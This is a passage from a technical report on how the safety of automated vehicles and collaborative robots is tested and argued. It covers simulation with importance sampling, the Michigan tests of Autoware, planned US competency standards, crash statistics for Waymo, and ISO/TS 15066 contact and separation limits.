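$$\hat P(\text{crash})=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}W(x_i)\,I(x_i),\qquad W(x)=\prod_k\frac{P(u_k\mid s_k)}{q(u_k\mid s_k)}$$

Here *n* is the number of simulated trips, and *I(x<sub>i</sub>)* is 1 if trip *i* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. At each time step *k*, *P* is the probability of the other cars' actions *u<sub>k</sub>* in situation *s<sub>k</sub>* in ordinary traffic, and *q* is their probability in the adversarial version. The weight *W* is the product of the ratios *P*/*q* over all time steps in the trip.

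Suppose another car runs a red light in front of the tested vehicle on one lap in 10,000, and the vehicle crashes in a fifth of those cases. The true rate is 2 crashes per 100,000 laps, so 1,000 ordinary laps would almost certainly produce none. If the simulator raises the chance of a red-light runner to one lap in ten, 1,000 laps produce about 20 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the true chance of a red-light runner divided by the simulated chance, 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the estimate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or 2 per 100,000. Its standard error is about 22 percent. Matching that precision in ordinary traffic would take about a million laps.

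The estimate is correct on average, but one set of runs can still mislead. The simulator has no information about the tested system's weaknesses, so it uses a model of human driving to estimate which actions are dangerous. Suppose the vehicle also has a fault that no human driver has, which causes one crash per 100,000 laps in apparently harmless traffic and raises the true crash rate from 2 to 3 per 100,000. A test of 1,000 laps will miss this fault 99 percent of the time and give an estimate of about 2. If the fault appears, that single crash has a weight of about 1.1 and pushes the estimate to more than 110 per 100,000.

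Importance sampling also cannot correct for events that the traffic model never produces. If no simulated tow truck pulls a pickup backwards at an angle, crashes with pickups towed that way contribute nothing to the estimate, however many laps the vehicle drives. Researchers can add such an event only once they know about it, so the traffic model also depends on a complete list of events.

### What the Michigan tests found

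Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. They chose 14 competencies for city driving in daylight and good weather at up to 30 mph, covering crash types that made up 63.3 percent of all crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. Autoware passed the tests for six of the 14 competencies.

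| Competency | Test cases | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79 percent |
| Oncoming vehicle partly in the lane | 51 | 71 percent |
| Other vehicle turning left | 99 | 56 percent |
| Other vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46 percent |
| Making a right turn | 37 | 32 percent |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7 percent |
| Other vehicle turning right | 72 | 3 percent |
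| Making an unprotected left turn | 91 | 3 percent |
| The six competencies it passed | 286 | None |

In the test, Autoware never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk but hit 79 percent of those who crossed elsewhere, as the woman in Tempe did. The test deliberately includes many difficult encounters, so this rate is not a collision rate for ordinary streets.

None of these collisions involved a perception failure, because the researchers had bypassed Autoware's perception software and given the rest of the system the exact position of every road user. A developer could therefore have found and fixed every perception failure and still had a vehicle that failed eight of the 14 competencies.

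The researchers also found that Autoware was mostly too cautious in the competencies it passed, for example by overreacting to cars that cut in. They count this as a weakness because unexpected braking can lead to rear-end crashes.

In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps. Its corrected crash rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. This shows that the method can detect a dangerous system. It does not indicate how safe robotaxis are, because Autoware is a research platform that may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

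The laps also exposed three specific problems:

- When a car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around it and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. The developers fixed it after the researchers reported it.
- When Autoware had the right of way, it didn't respond to aggressive drivers until they were already in its path. This led to several crashes, particularly in roundabouts.
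- Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights.

The last problem the test found was already listed in Autoware's manual as a known limitation. The roundabout fault is a reason to be cautious about the 95 percent confidence figure. The competency test assumes that a pass also covers similar cases, but Autoware could handle one merging car and get stuck behind another in almost the same position.

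Liu and colleagues then tried both tests on a real track. A Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, a version that Tesla has since replaced, faced a dummy car turning left and a dummy child crossing the road. Robotic platforms moved the dummies, and the Tesla relied on its own sensors. It passed all ten cases. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because even if the cases had been a random sample, a true failure rate of up to 26 percent would still be plausible at 95 percent confidence.

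For the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove a real Lincoln among virtual cars, again without its perception software. In one trial, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it.

### Comparison with an attentive driver

The Michigan tests compare a vehicle with the average human driver, whose record includes crashes caused by drink, fatigue and phones. Waymo also uses a stricter benchmark, a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The model estimates when this driver would realise that another road user was doing something unexpected, and how they would then brake or steer.

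In 2022, Waymo published a comparison based on reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. In simulation, it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either the model driver or its own system. The model driver avoided 62.5 percent of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent. Waymo's system avoided 75 percent and reduced the risk by 93 percent.

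An attentive driver is a fairer reference than the people in the original crashes, who had failed to avoid them. But Waymo developed both the system and the model, and the set of crashes was so small that the difference between 62.5 and 75 percent amounts to a few cases. Like Waymo's estimate for the Santa Monica crash, the comparison also starts from a conflict that somebody else caused, so it mainly tests how well the system reacts rather than how well it avoids conflicts.

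### The US plan for competency standards

US regulators now want to base a national standard on behavioural competencies. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described the plan in a July 2026 interview carried in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency would first ask the public and the industry for comments, then identify competencies and tests to measure them. Officials want to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA would still handle individual incidents through recalls and enforcement, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*.

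The Office of Management and Budget lists the project in the federal regulatory agenda as RIN 2127-AM99, "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment". The entry calls for "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests, and for metrics that predict and track the safety outcomes linked to each competency. It also presents a uniform federal approach as an answer to the patchwork of state rules.

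On 30 July, SAE International publicised a partnership between NHTSA and SAE's affiliate, SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, in a post reproduced in Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles*. The partnership funds A2SCEND, a $5 million consortium that will gather data for the standards over three years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Three years from July 2026 is after the presidential term ends, so NHTSA may have to write the rule before the consortium finishes.

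The rule is still at an early stage. The agenda set October 2026 for an advance notice, which asks for comments before the agency proposes any rule. Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* reports that the agency was still developing the notice in September. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a survey of the agency's recent actions dated 19 November, does not include the notice, though it mentions a workshop on ADS regulation planned for 1 and 2 December. There is currently no federal competency test for a vehicle to pass. In June, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary evaluation programme, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*.

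### Training for the test

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Morrison wants them to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. The law also requires NHTSA's vehicle standards to be objective and to have specific test procedures that others can replicate, according to the agency's *2026 SAE Conference Keynote* (2026).

The easiest way to satisfy this requirement is to publish a fixed set of cases, but developers can then tune their systems to those cases. A vehicle tuned to Michigan's 36 cut-in cases may not handle cut-ins well in general. Liu and colleagues reply that their Driving Intelligence Test is hard to game because the traffic behaves differently on every lap. But because of this randomness, a vehicle whose true crash rate is exactly at the limit will pass about half the time.

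Regulators could publish the range of conditions and the scoring method, then draw new cases for each test. A developer who trains a vehicle for the whole range has to give it something close to the ability the test is meant to measure. Manufacturers could run the same procedure many times beforehand and aim for a failure rate well below the limit, so that they would rarely fail through bad luck. Neither measure helps with situations outside the published range, which developers would have less reason to work on.

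### Putting perception errors back into the simulation

Autoware's results came from a simulation with perfect perception, so its crash rate with real sensors could be even higher. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding realistic simulated sensor data. This would also let them test end-to-end models, which need images as input. But a simulated camera may leave out the glare, dirt or odd reflections that cause trouble on real roads, so a vehicle could pass without being tested on them.

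Testers can also simulate the errors directly, using the perception error models that Ramamoorthy (2026) describes in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh. Such a model gives the probability that a detector will miss an object, based on properties such as the object's type, its height and how much of it is hidden. At each step of the simulation, the model determines whether the planner receives a detection of the object. Testers then check the resulting drive against a formal rule, such as always staying at least 2 metres from another car for the first 100 seconds.

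Crashes caused by missed detections may also be rare. If one run in 10,000 ends in a crash, testers need about 100 million ordinary runs to estimate that probability with a standard error of 1 percent of its value. Importance sampling helps here too, but the simulator now makes the detector's errors more frequent instead of the traffic more aggressive. The simulator can identify which errors matter by keeping the runs that came closest to breaking the rule, making similar errors more likely, and repeating. Ramamoorthy also describes using such results to find where errors are most dangerous and to train the perception system to avoid those errors first.

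An error model can reproduce only the patterns in the data it was built from. If those data contain no yellow raincoats, the model will give a person wearing one the same chance of being detected as anyone else. It will also understate the danger if it treats missed detections in successive camera frames as independent. The choice of scenario matters too. Ramamoorthy asks whether it is "big enough", since a rule about the distance to one car does not cover who should go first at an intersection.

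Testers can partly get around this by injecting failures without specifying a cause. They might make the vehicle completely miss randomly chosen pedestrians and record how often it crashes. This covers misses caused by a raincoat, low sun or something nobody has thought of. Suppose the vehicle meets a pedestrian in its path once every 100 miles, and half of all complete misses lead to a crash. To keep such crashes below one per 100 million miles, it must completely miss no more than one pedestrian in 500,000. The developer can calculate this limit without a list of causes, but still needs evidence that the real vehicle stays within it. Showing that with 95 percent confidence would take about 1.5 million encounters without a complete miss, or 150 million miles of driving on the same software.

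## What crash statistics can and cannot establish

The 150 million miles in that example come from a simple rule about events that have not happened yet. Developers can use the same rule to argue for safety without listing failures. They drive far enough, count the crashes, injuries and deaths, and compare the rates with those of human drivers. The count covers harm from every cause, including those no engineer thought of. It is therefore direct evidence about one premise of the enumeration argument, that the failures a developer missed carry little combined risk.

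### Driving without a death

Suppose a fleet has on average *λ* deaths per mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then e<sup>−λn</sup>. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest death rate that is still plausible after *n* such miles:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

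A fleet with a higher death rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a death. Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence. It describes how hard the test was to pass, and does not mean the fleet is 95 percent likely to be safe.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it, so they concluded that developers could not prove safety this way before putting cars on sale. Waymo's fleet now drives four million miles a week, which adds up to 275 million miles in about 16 months.

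If someone dies during the test, the fleet has to drive more miles to pass. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, start from a human rate of one death per 85 million miles. At that rate, a fleet needs to drive 255 million miles with no deaths, 403 million with one or 535 million with two. Even a fleet with a death rate 20 percent below the human one would probably fail the original test, because it has only a 9 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

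### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

Over five billion miles, human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause about 54 deaths, and a fleet that is 20 percent safer would cause about 43. But a count that averages 43 varies by about 6.6 either way by chance. The gap of 11 deaths is just large enough to be statistically significant, so the fleet has only an even chance of showing a significant difference. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it must drive 11 billion miles to raise that chance to 80 percent. The required distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the improvement, so showing a 5 percent improvement takes 215 billion miles.

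More common events need far fewer miles.

| Human benchmark | Events per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show the fleet is no worse | Miles to show it is 20 percent better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Waymo has now driven far enough to measure the rates in the injury and crash rows of the table. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that these rates can be used to infer the death rate only if automated cars have the same mix of minor and fatal crashes as human drivers. A car that has few minor crashes could still have a rare failure that is usually fatal.

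### Starting from what engineers already believe

The zero-death rule does not use anything engineers knew about the car before road testing. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge by assigning a prior probability to each possible death rate, then updating those probabilities with data from the test miles. But nobody can justify a complete set of prior probabilities for a new car, and when deaths are rare, the choice of probabilities strongly affects the result.

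*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from an assessor. The assessor states a target death rate *ε*, the probability *θ* that the car already meets it, and a minimum death rate that no real vehicle could go below, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. Many prior beliefs fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest final confidence.

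If nobody has died, the worst case is a car that only just meets the target with probability *θ*, and is otherwise barely worse than *p*, the death rate the assessor wants to rule out. After *n* miles, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p* is

$$C=\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

Zhao and colleagues set *p* to the human rate and *ε* to a hundredth of it. They calculated the miles needed for 95 percent confidence at prior beliefs of 10 and 90 percent. The other two rows come from the same formula.

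| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 95 percent | None |

An assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence needs almost exactly as much driving as RAND calculated. Starting at 90 percent reduces the driving by three quarters, and starting at 95 percent removes the need for it. The safety argument then depends mostly on the reasons for the prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. But "100 times safer" is a lot to believe in advance, given that Waymo's own figure for serious injuries, after 271 million miles, is about 20 times.

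By the same mathematics, a single death also raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas the classical rule would require about 435 million. The increase is so large because the worst case is now a car that is either almost perfect or no better than a person. An almost perfect car would be very unlikely to have killed anyone, so the death suggests that the car is no better than a person.

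### Varying conditions and imperfect monitors

All these calculations use one average accident rate, as if a mile on a quiet sunny street carried the same risk as a mile downtown in heavy rain. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2026) replaces the average with a separate rate for each operating condition and estimates how often the car encounters each one.

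The mix of driving conditions can reverse the conclusion drawn from total mileage. In a contrived example from Popov's keynote talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), assessors expect a fleet to drive 10 percent of its miles in the riskiest of five conditions. The fleet drives 500 miles without an accident, but 127 of those miles are in that condition. The estimated accident rate falls in each of the five conditions, but the overall estimate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles because the fleet drives in risky conditions more than the assessors expected. An assessor who knew only the total mileage would become more confident in the fleet's safety.

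Popov found that conservative Bayesian inference was slightly more optimistic than this model when there were no accidents, and so pessimistic after two accidents in 500 miles that it was hardly useful. The first result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees caution only if a single constant rate describes the driving. When that assumption is wrong, the method can't be relied on to be cautious.

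The talk also examines how much a car can rely on safety monitors, the kind of subsystem that might justify a strong prior belief. In Popov's model, based partly on drone recordings of German highways, a car meets about 197 hazards an hour. If promptly detected hazards never cause accidents, the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours stays below 4 percent in the cases studied. If monitor failures let one in a million of them cause an accident, the chance rises to about 80 percent, because the car meets about 1.8 million hazards in that time. The numbers depend on what counts as a hazard, but a monitor that works 99.9999 percent of the time may not be good enough.

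Assessors also lose information when they count failures without recording their type. Braking needlessly and failing to brake each count as one failure of a monitor, though their consequences are very different. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

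### Waymo's crashes compared with people's

Waymo publishes its crashes and its driverless miles. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo's peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles found 79 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists reductions of 96 percent in crashes at intersections, 92 percent in crashes with pedestrians and 82 percent in crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists.

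Waymo's latest figures cover 271 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. They count every crash regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Reduction | Crashes fewer than the human benchmark | Implied Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82 percent | 841 | About 185 |
| Airbag deployment | 82 percent | 357 | About 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95 percent | 55 | About 3 |

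The last row is based on very few crashes. If three such crashes occurred where human drivers would have had 58, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, accounting only for chance. Even the low end of that range is a large improvement.

The main difficulty in comparing the crash rates of autonomous vehicles and human drivers is that companies report nearly every crash and people do not. About half of human drivers' crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Waymo's researchers have dealt with this by adding an estimate of the unreported human crashes or by comparing only severe crashes. A study with the insurer Swiss Re instead used insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports.

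*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It uses the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. The researchers narrowed 1,692 records, covering July 2021 to December 2024, to 736 real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

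The Waymo cars had driven about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways, drove 222 billion miles and had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements. Waymo's rate was 1.28 involvements per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
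| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| No injury | 43 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.49 |
| Side or angled impact | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The totals are convincing, but the pedestrian and cyclist rows contain too few crashes to support a conclusion. Results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, based on two crashes.

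The weakest step is judging which crashes people would report. Teoh and colleagues excluded 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor, and if they had counted them all, Waymo would have had a higher rate than people. The two rates would be equal if about 139 of the 308 had been wrongly excluded. Police involvement offers a rough check. The reports mention it for 68 percent of the crashes coded "yes", 42 percent of the "maybes" and 16 percent of those excluded. If these shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, and counting only those puts Waymo's rate about 59 percent below people's. The coding affects the size of the benefit but doesn't seem to determine whether there is one.

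Waymo told Claims Journal that the study validates the company's earlier analysis. The study supports Waymo's method of comparison, but it uses Waymo's own mileage figures and most of the same miles, so it is not a fresh sample.

### Deaths, and the other fleets

The IIHS data contain no deaths in crashes involving automated cars. Human drivers on the same kinds of road had 4,895 fatal crash involvements, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 involvements, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about a third of the time. The absence of deaths up to 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that automated cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers.

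At the human rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal involvements. Waymo's headline category of "serious injury or worse" combines deaths with serious injuries and contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal. If none or one was fatal, the fleet's fatal crash rate would be below the human rate at 95 percent confidence. If two or three were, the fleet's rate would probably still be lower, but there would be too little evidence to establish that at 95 percent confidence. If the benchmark is instead RAND's national death rate, even zero deaths in 271 million miles would fall just short of that confidence level.

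Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for other companies. Teoh and colleagues found 41 possibly police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars and ten crashes involving Zoox vehicles, but neither company published the mileage needed to interpret those counts, and no federal rule requires them to. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warns that the present data system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, place and mode of operation.

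### New software and new places

Koopman, Kane and Black argue that developers should generally take no credit for miles driven before the last change that could affect safety, because a repair may introduce a new fault. Applied strictly, this rule would make the test based on deaths impossible, because Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for 16 months. The school-bus fix alone came less than three months after the faulty release.

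Zhao and colleagues reply that a constant rate can be a reasonable first approximation if a stable safety subsystem, rather than the changing learned software, determines how often the whole car fails. Waymo's record gives some support for pooling miles across releases. Its reduction in injury crashes was 79 percent at 56.7 million miles, and 82 percent both at the 220 million miles that Waymo (2026) reported in June and at the latest total. This stability is evidence that the company's process for changing software has worked so far, but it is weaker evidence about the release now on the road.

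Waymo drives enough to check each release's effect on injury crashes. Its fleet covers about 32 million miles in eight weeks and would normally have about 22 injury crashes in that time. A release that doubled the rate would produce about 44, which the company would notice. The company would probably not notice a release that doubled the death rate.

A car may also need more testing when it moves to a new city. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has completed its 69 million miles in one city. If an assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. At 99 percent confidence it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor's strong prior belief applied only to the first city.

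In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a milder change, from winter to summer in one city. They assume that difficult situations fall from 14 to 9 percent of the total, so they are 90 percent confident that summer is no worse than winter. Even so, 1,000 winter situations without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

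Adding freeways is a larger change than a new season. The IIHS study excluded them because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time, although 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Popov's approach suggests a partial remedy: keep a separate crash rate for each condition, then weight the rates by how often each condition is expected in the new place. This works for a city with more rain, but it cannot supply a rate for closed freeway lanes if the fleet has never encountered any.

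### Failures shared by a whole fleet

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each mile is an independent trial. But cars with the same software share its weaknesses, and Koopman, Kane and Black argue that some triggers, such as clock changes, blizzards and coordinated attacks on a security flaw, affect many cars at once.

Suppose such an event happens once every ten years on average and makes 1 percent of a fleet of 4,000 cars crash fatally, killing 40 people. That averages four deaths a year. Human drivers would cause about 2.3 deaths over the 208 million miles the fleet covers each year, so the fleet is more dangerous. Yet it has a 61 percent chance of driving for five years, and more than a billion miles, without the event happening. Adding cars would not reveal the risk sooner, because the chance of the event depends on how many years pass, not how many miles the fleet drives.

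Koopman, Kane and Black suggest that a developer could watch closely for near misses and respond before a similar situation causes a loss. This is a good defence against failures that appear in one car at a time, but it doesn't help when the first occurrence affects the whole fleet within a few hours. They note that a developer who relies on monitoring has to address that possibility separately.

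### Which drivers, and which harms

The IIHS benchmark is the average human driver rather than an attentive one. Teoh and colleagues say that beating this average does not make a system "safe", but they defend the comparison because it reflects how people actually drive. The average has also changed over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved.

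Even within one city, Waymo may drive more on slow streets than human drivers do, and severe crashes are rarer there. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. Nobody can correct for such a difference without mileage by speed limit, which neither Waymo nor the government provides.

Empty cars also complicate the injury figures. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car had nobody inside, so fewer people were there to get hurt. Waymo's researchers have replied that this is a real benefit to the public. Teoh and colleagues accept the point, but add that robotaxis could cancel the benefit if they increase total traffic. However, empty cars cannot explain why crashes without injuries were also 63 percent less frequent.

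Crash statistics omit some harms. Besides school-bus violations, an opinion piece in Streetsblog USA mentions blocked ambulances and obstructed bike lanes, though it does not dispute the lower crash rate.

### Evidence that arrives after the risk

A developer cannot collect a crash record until the car shares the road with people. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot programmes, and rules that regulators revise as evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe a more formal method by Bishop and others, called confidence bootstrapping. The developer starts with a small deployment, calculates a cautious lower bound on the chance of driving the next stretch without a failure, and expands the deployment as safe driving raises that bound.

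Staged deployment limits how many people an unsafe system can hurt before somebody notices. It works best for crashes and injuries, which happen often enough to reveal a problem while the fleet is still small. Deaths are rarer, so they reveal a problem later. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would still have about a one in three chance of completing its first ten million miles without killing anybody, so the decision to start deployment has to rest on other evidence.

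## Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

Most industrial robots need simpler safety evidence before deployment than self-driving cars do, because their safety depends little on perception. A welding robot in a car plant typically works inside a fence, and opening the gate trips a switch that stops the robot. The safety case doesn't have to list the ways the robot might fail to recognise a person, because nobody should be within its reach. It covers a few mechanical questions instead, such as whether the gate switch works and whether somebody could restart the robot while a technician is inside.

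### Contact that does little harm

Collaborative robots work beside people without a fence. One way to make this safe is to limit how hard the robot can press or hit. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets such limits for 29 places on the body, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, also includes contact limits. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, says the limits depend on whether the robot clamps a body part in place or only pushes it. Pressure limits matter most for edges and corners, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the new edition also specifies how to test the maximum force of "Class I" robots, one of its two classes.

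The pressure limits come from experiments on pain. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes tests in which 100 people pressed a button when pressure on their body began to hurt. For clamping, the specification sets the limit at the 75th percentile of these thresholds, so about three quarters of people would already feel slight pain at that pressure. The limits are therefore meant to prevent injury but allow some discomfort.

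Researchers later tested 112 people of working age and proposed new limits, including these for blunt contact.

| Place on the body | Clamping | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Temple | 60 N | 90 N |
| Breastbone | 80 N | 110 N |
| Abdomen | 60 N | 90 N |
| Back of the hand | 150 N | 250 N |

Engineers then have to convert a force limit into a speed limit. If body tissue behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, the peak force of an impact at speed *v* is roughly

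$$F=v\sqrt{\mu k},\qquad \mu=\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

Here *m<sub>R</sub>* is the moving mass of the robot and *m<sub>H</sub>* is the mass of the body part. If a robot arm with a moving mass of 10 kg hits a 40 kg torso with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, the arm must be moving no faster than about 0.25 m/s to keep the force below 110 N. Doubling its speed would double the force.

Real tissue does not behave like a simple spring, so testers also measure the force and pressure of contact. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* describes tests of the complete application, including the tool and the workpiece. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) drove a robot arm into a measuring device ten times at each of five speeds and worked out the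 highest permissible speed for each body part.

A robot within these limits can completely fail to detect a person and still not injure them, but this depends on what the robot is holding. A push of 60 N spread over 2 cm² produces 30 N/cm², which is below the proposed clamping limit for the temple. The same push through a blade with a contact area of 0.01 cm² produces 6,000 N/cm². A factory can list the tools and workpieces a robot will handle, but a household robot might pick up almost anything.

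### Keeping a protective distance

A robot limited to 0.25 m/s is slow. With speed and separation monitoring, it can work faster while people are far away, and it slows down or stops before anyone reaches it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the protective distance from ISO/TS 15066 as a sum of six terms:

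$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot's arm moves towards them at 2.5 m/s. The system takes half a second to react and another half a second to stop the arm.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S<sub>h</sub>* | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.5 + 0.5) | 1.60 m |
| *S<sub>r</sub>* | The robot's movement while it reacts | 2.5 × 0.5 | 1.25 m |
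| *S<sub>s</sub>* | The robot's movement while it stops | Manufacturer's data | 0.07 m |
| *C* | How far a body part can enter the monitored area before detection | 8 × (50 − 14) mm, for a sensor that detects objects 50 mm wide | 0.29 m |
| *Z<sub>d</sub>* | Error in the person's measured position | Assumed | 0.10 m |
| *Z<sub>r</sub>* | Error in the robot's position | Assumed | 0.01 m |
| *S<sub>p</sub>* | Protective distance | Sum | 3.32 m |

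Himmelsbach and colleagues leave out the last three terms in their example and get 2.92 metres. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.41 metres.

The reasoning resembles the safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but engineers know much more about how an arm bolted to a factory floor brakes than about how a car brakes on an icy road. The assumption about people's speed is weaker. The specification uses 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, when no sensor measures the person's speed. Somebody running at 4 m/s would cover 4 metres in the same second, which would increase the required distance to 5.72 metres.

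### Why presence sensors usually do this job

The monitoring system only has to detect an object, not recognise it. A safety laser scanner stops the robot whether the object is a person, a box or another machine, so misclassifying it cannot cause an injury.

Engineers can also estimate how often such a sensor will fail dangerously from the failure rates of its parts and the share of faults that its self-checks catch. Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* reports on a sensor certified to SIL 2 and PL d, two common reliability grades for safety equipment. Its probability of dangerous failure is below one in a million per operating hour. A similar calculation for a person detector that uses machine learning would omit its most important failures, because the detector can miss someone even when every part works as designed. To demonstrate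 the same failure rate by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, a developer would need about three million hours of testing without a dangerous miss.

A presence sensor causes unnecessary stops. Himmelsbach and colleagues use a thermal camera to distinguish people from machines, so that a robot arm need not stop when a driverless cart passes. If nothing in the image is warmer than 24 °C, the system assumes that no person is present and drops the first term of the formula. In their example, this reduces the required distance from 2.92 to 1.32 metres.

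They point out that mistaking a warm machine for a person only slows production. Failing to recognise a person is dangerous, because the arm could then keep moving at full speed when the person is only 1.32 metres away. In their tests, a camera with a narrow view clearly detected a person up to 4 metres away, but one with a wide view could not distinguish a person from an empty room beyond about 2 metres. Heavy clothing could cause the same mistake, because it hides much of the body's heat. Adding a classifier to make the robot more efficient therefore means that the safety case must address perception failures again.

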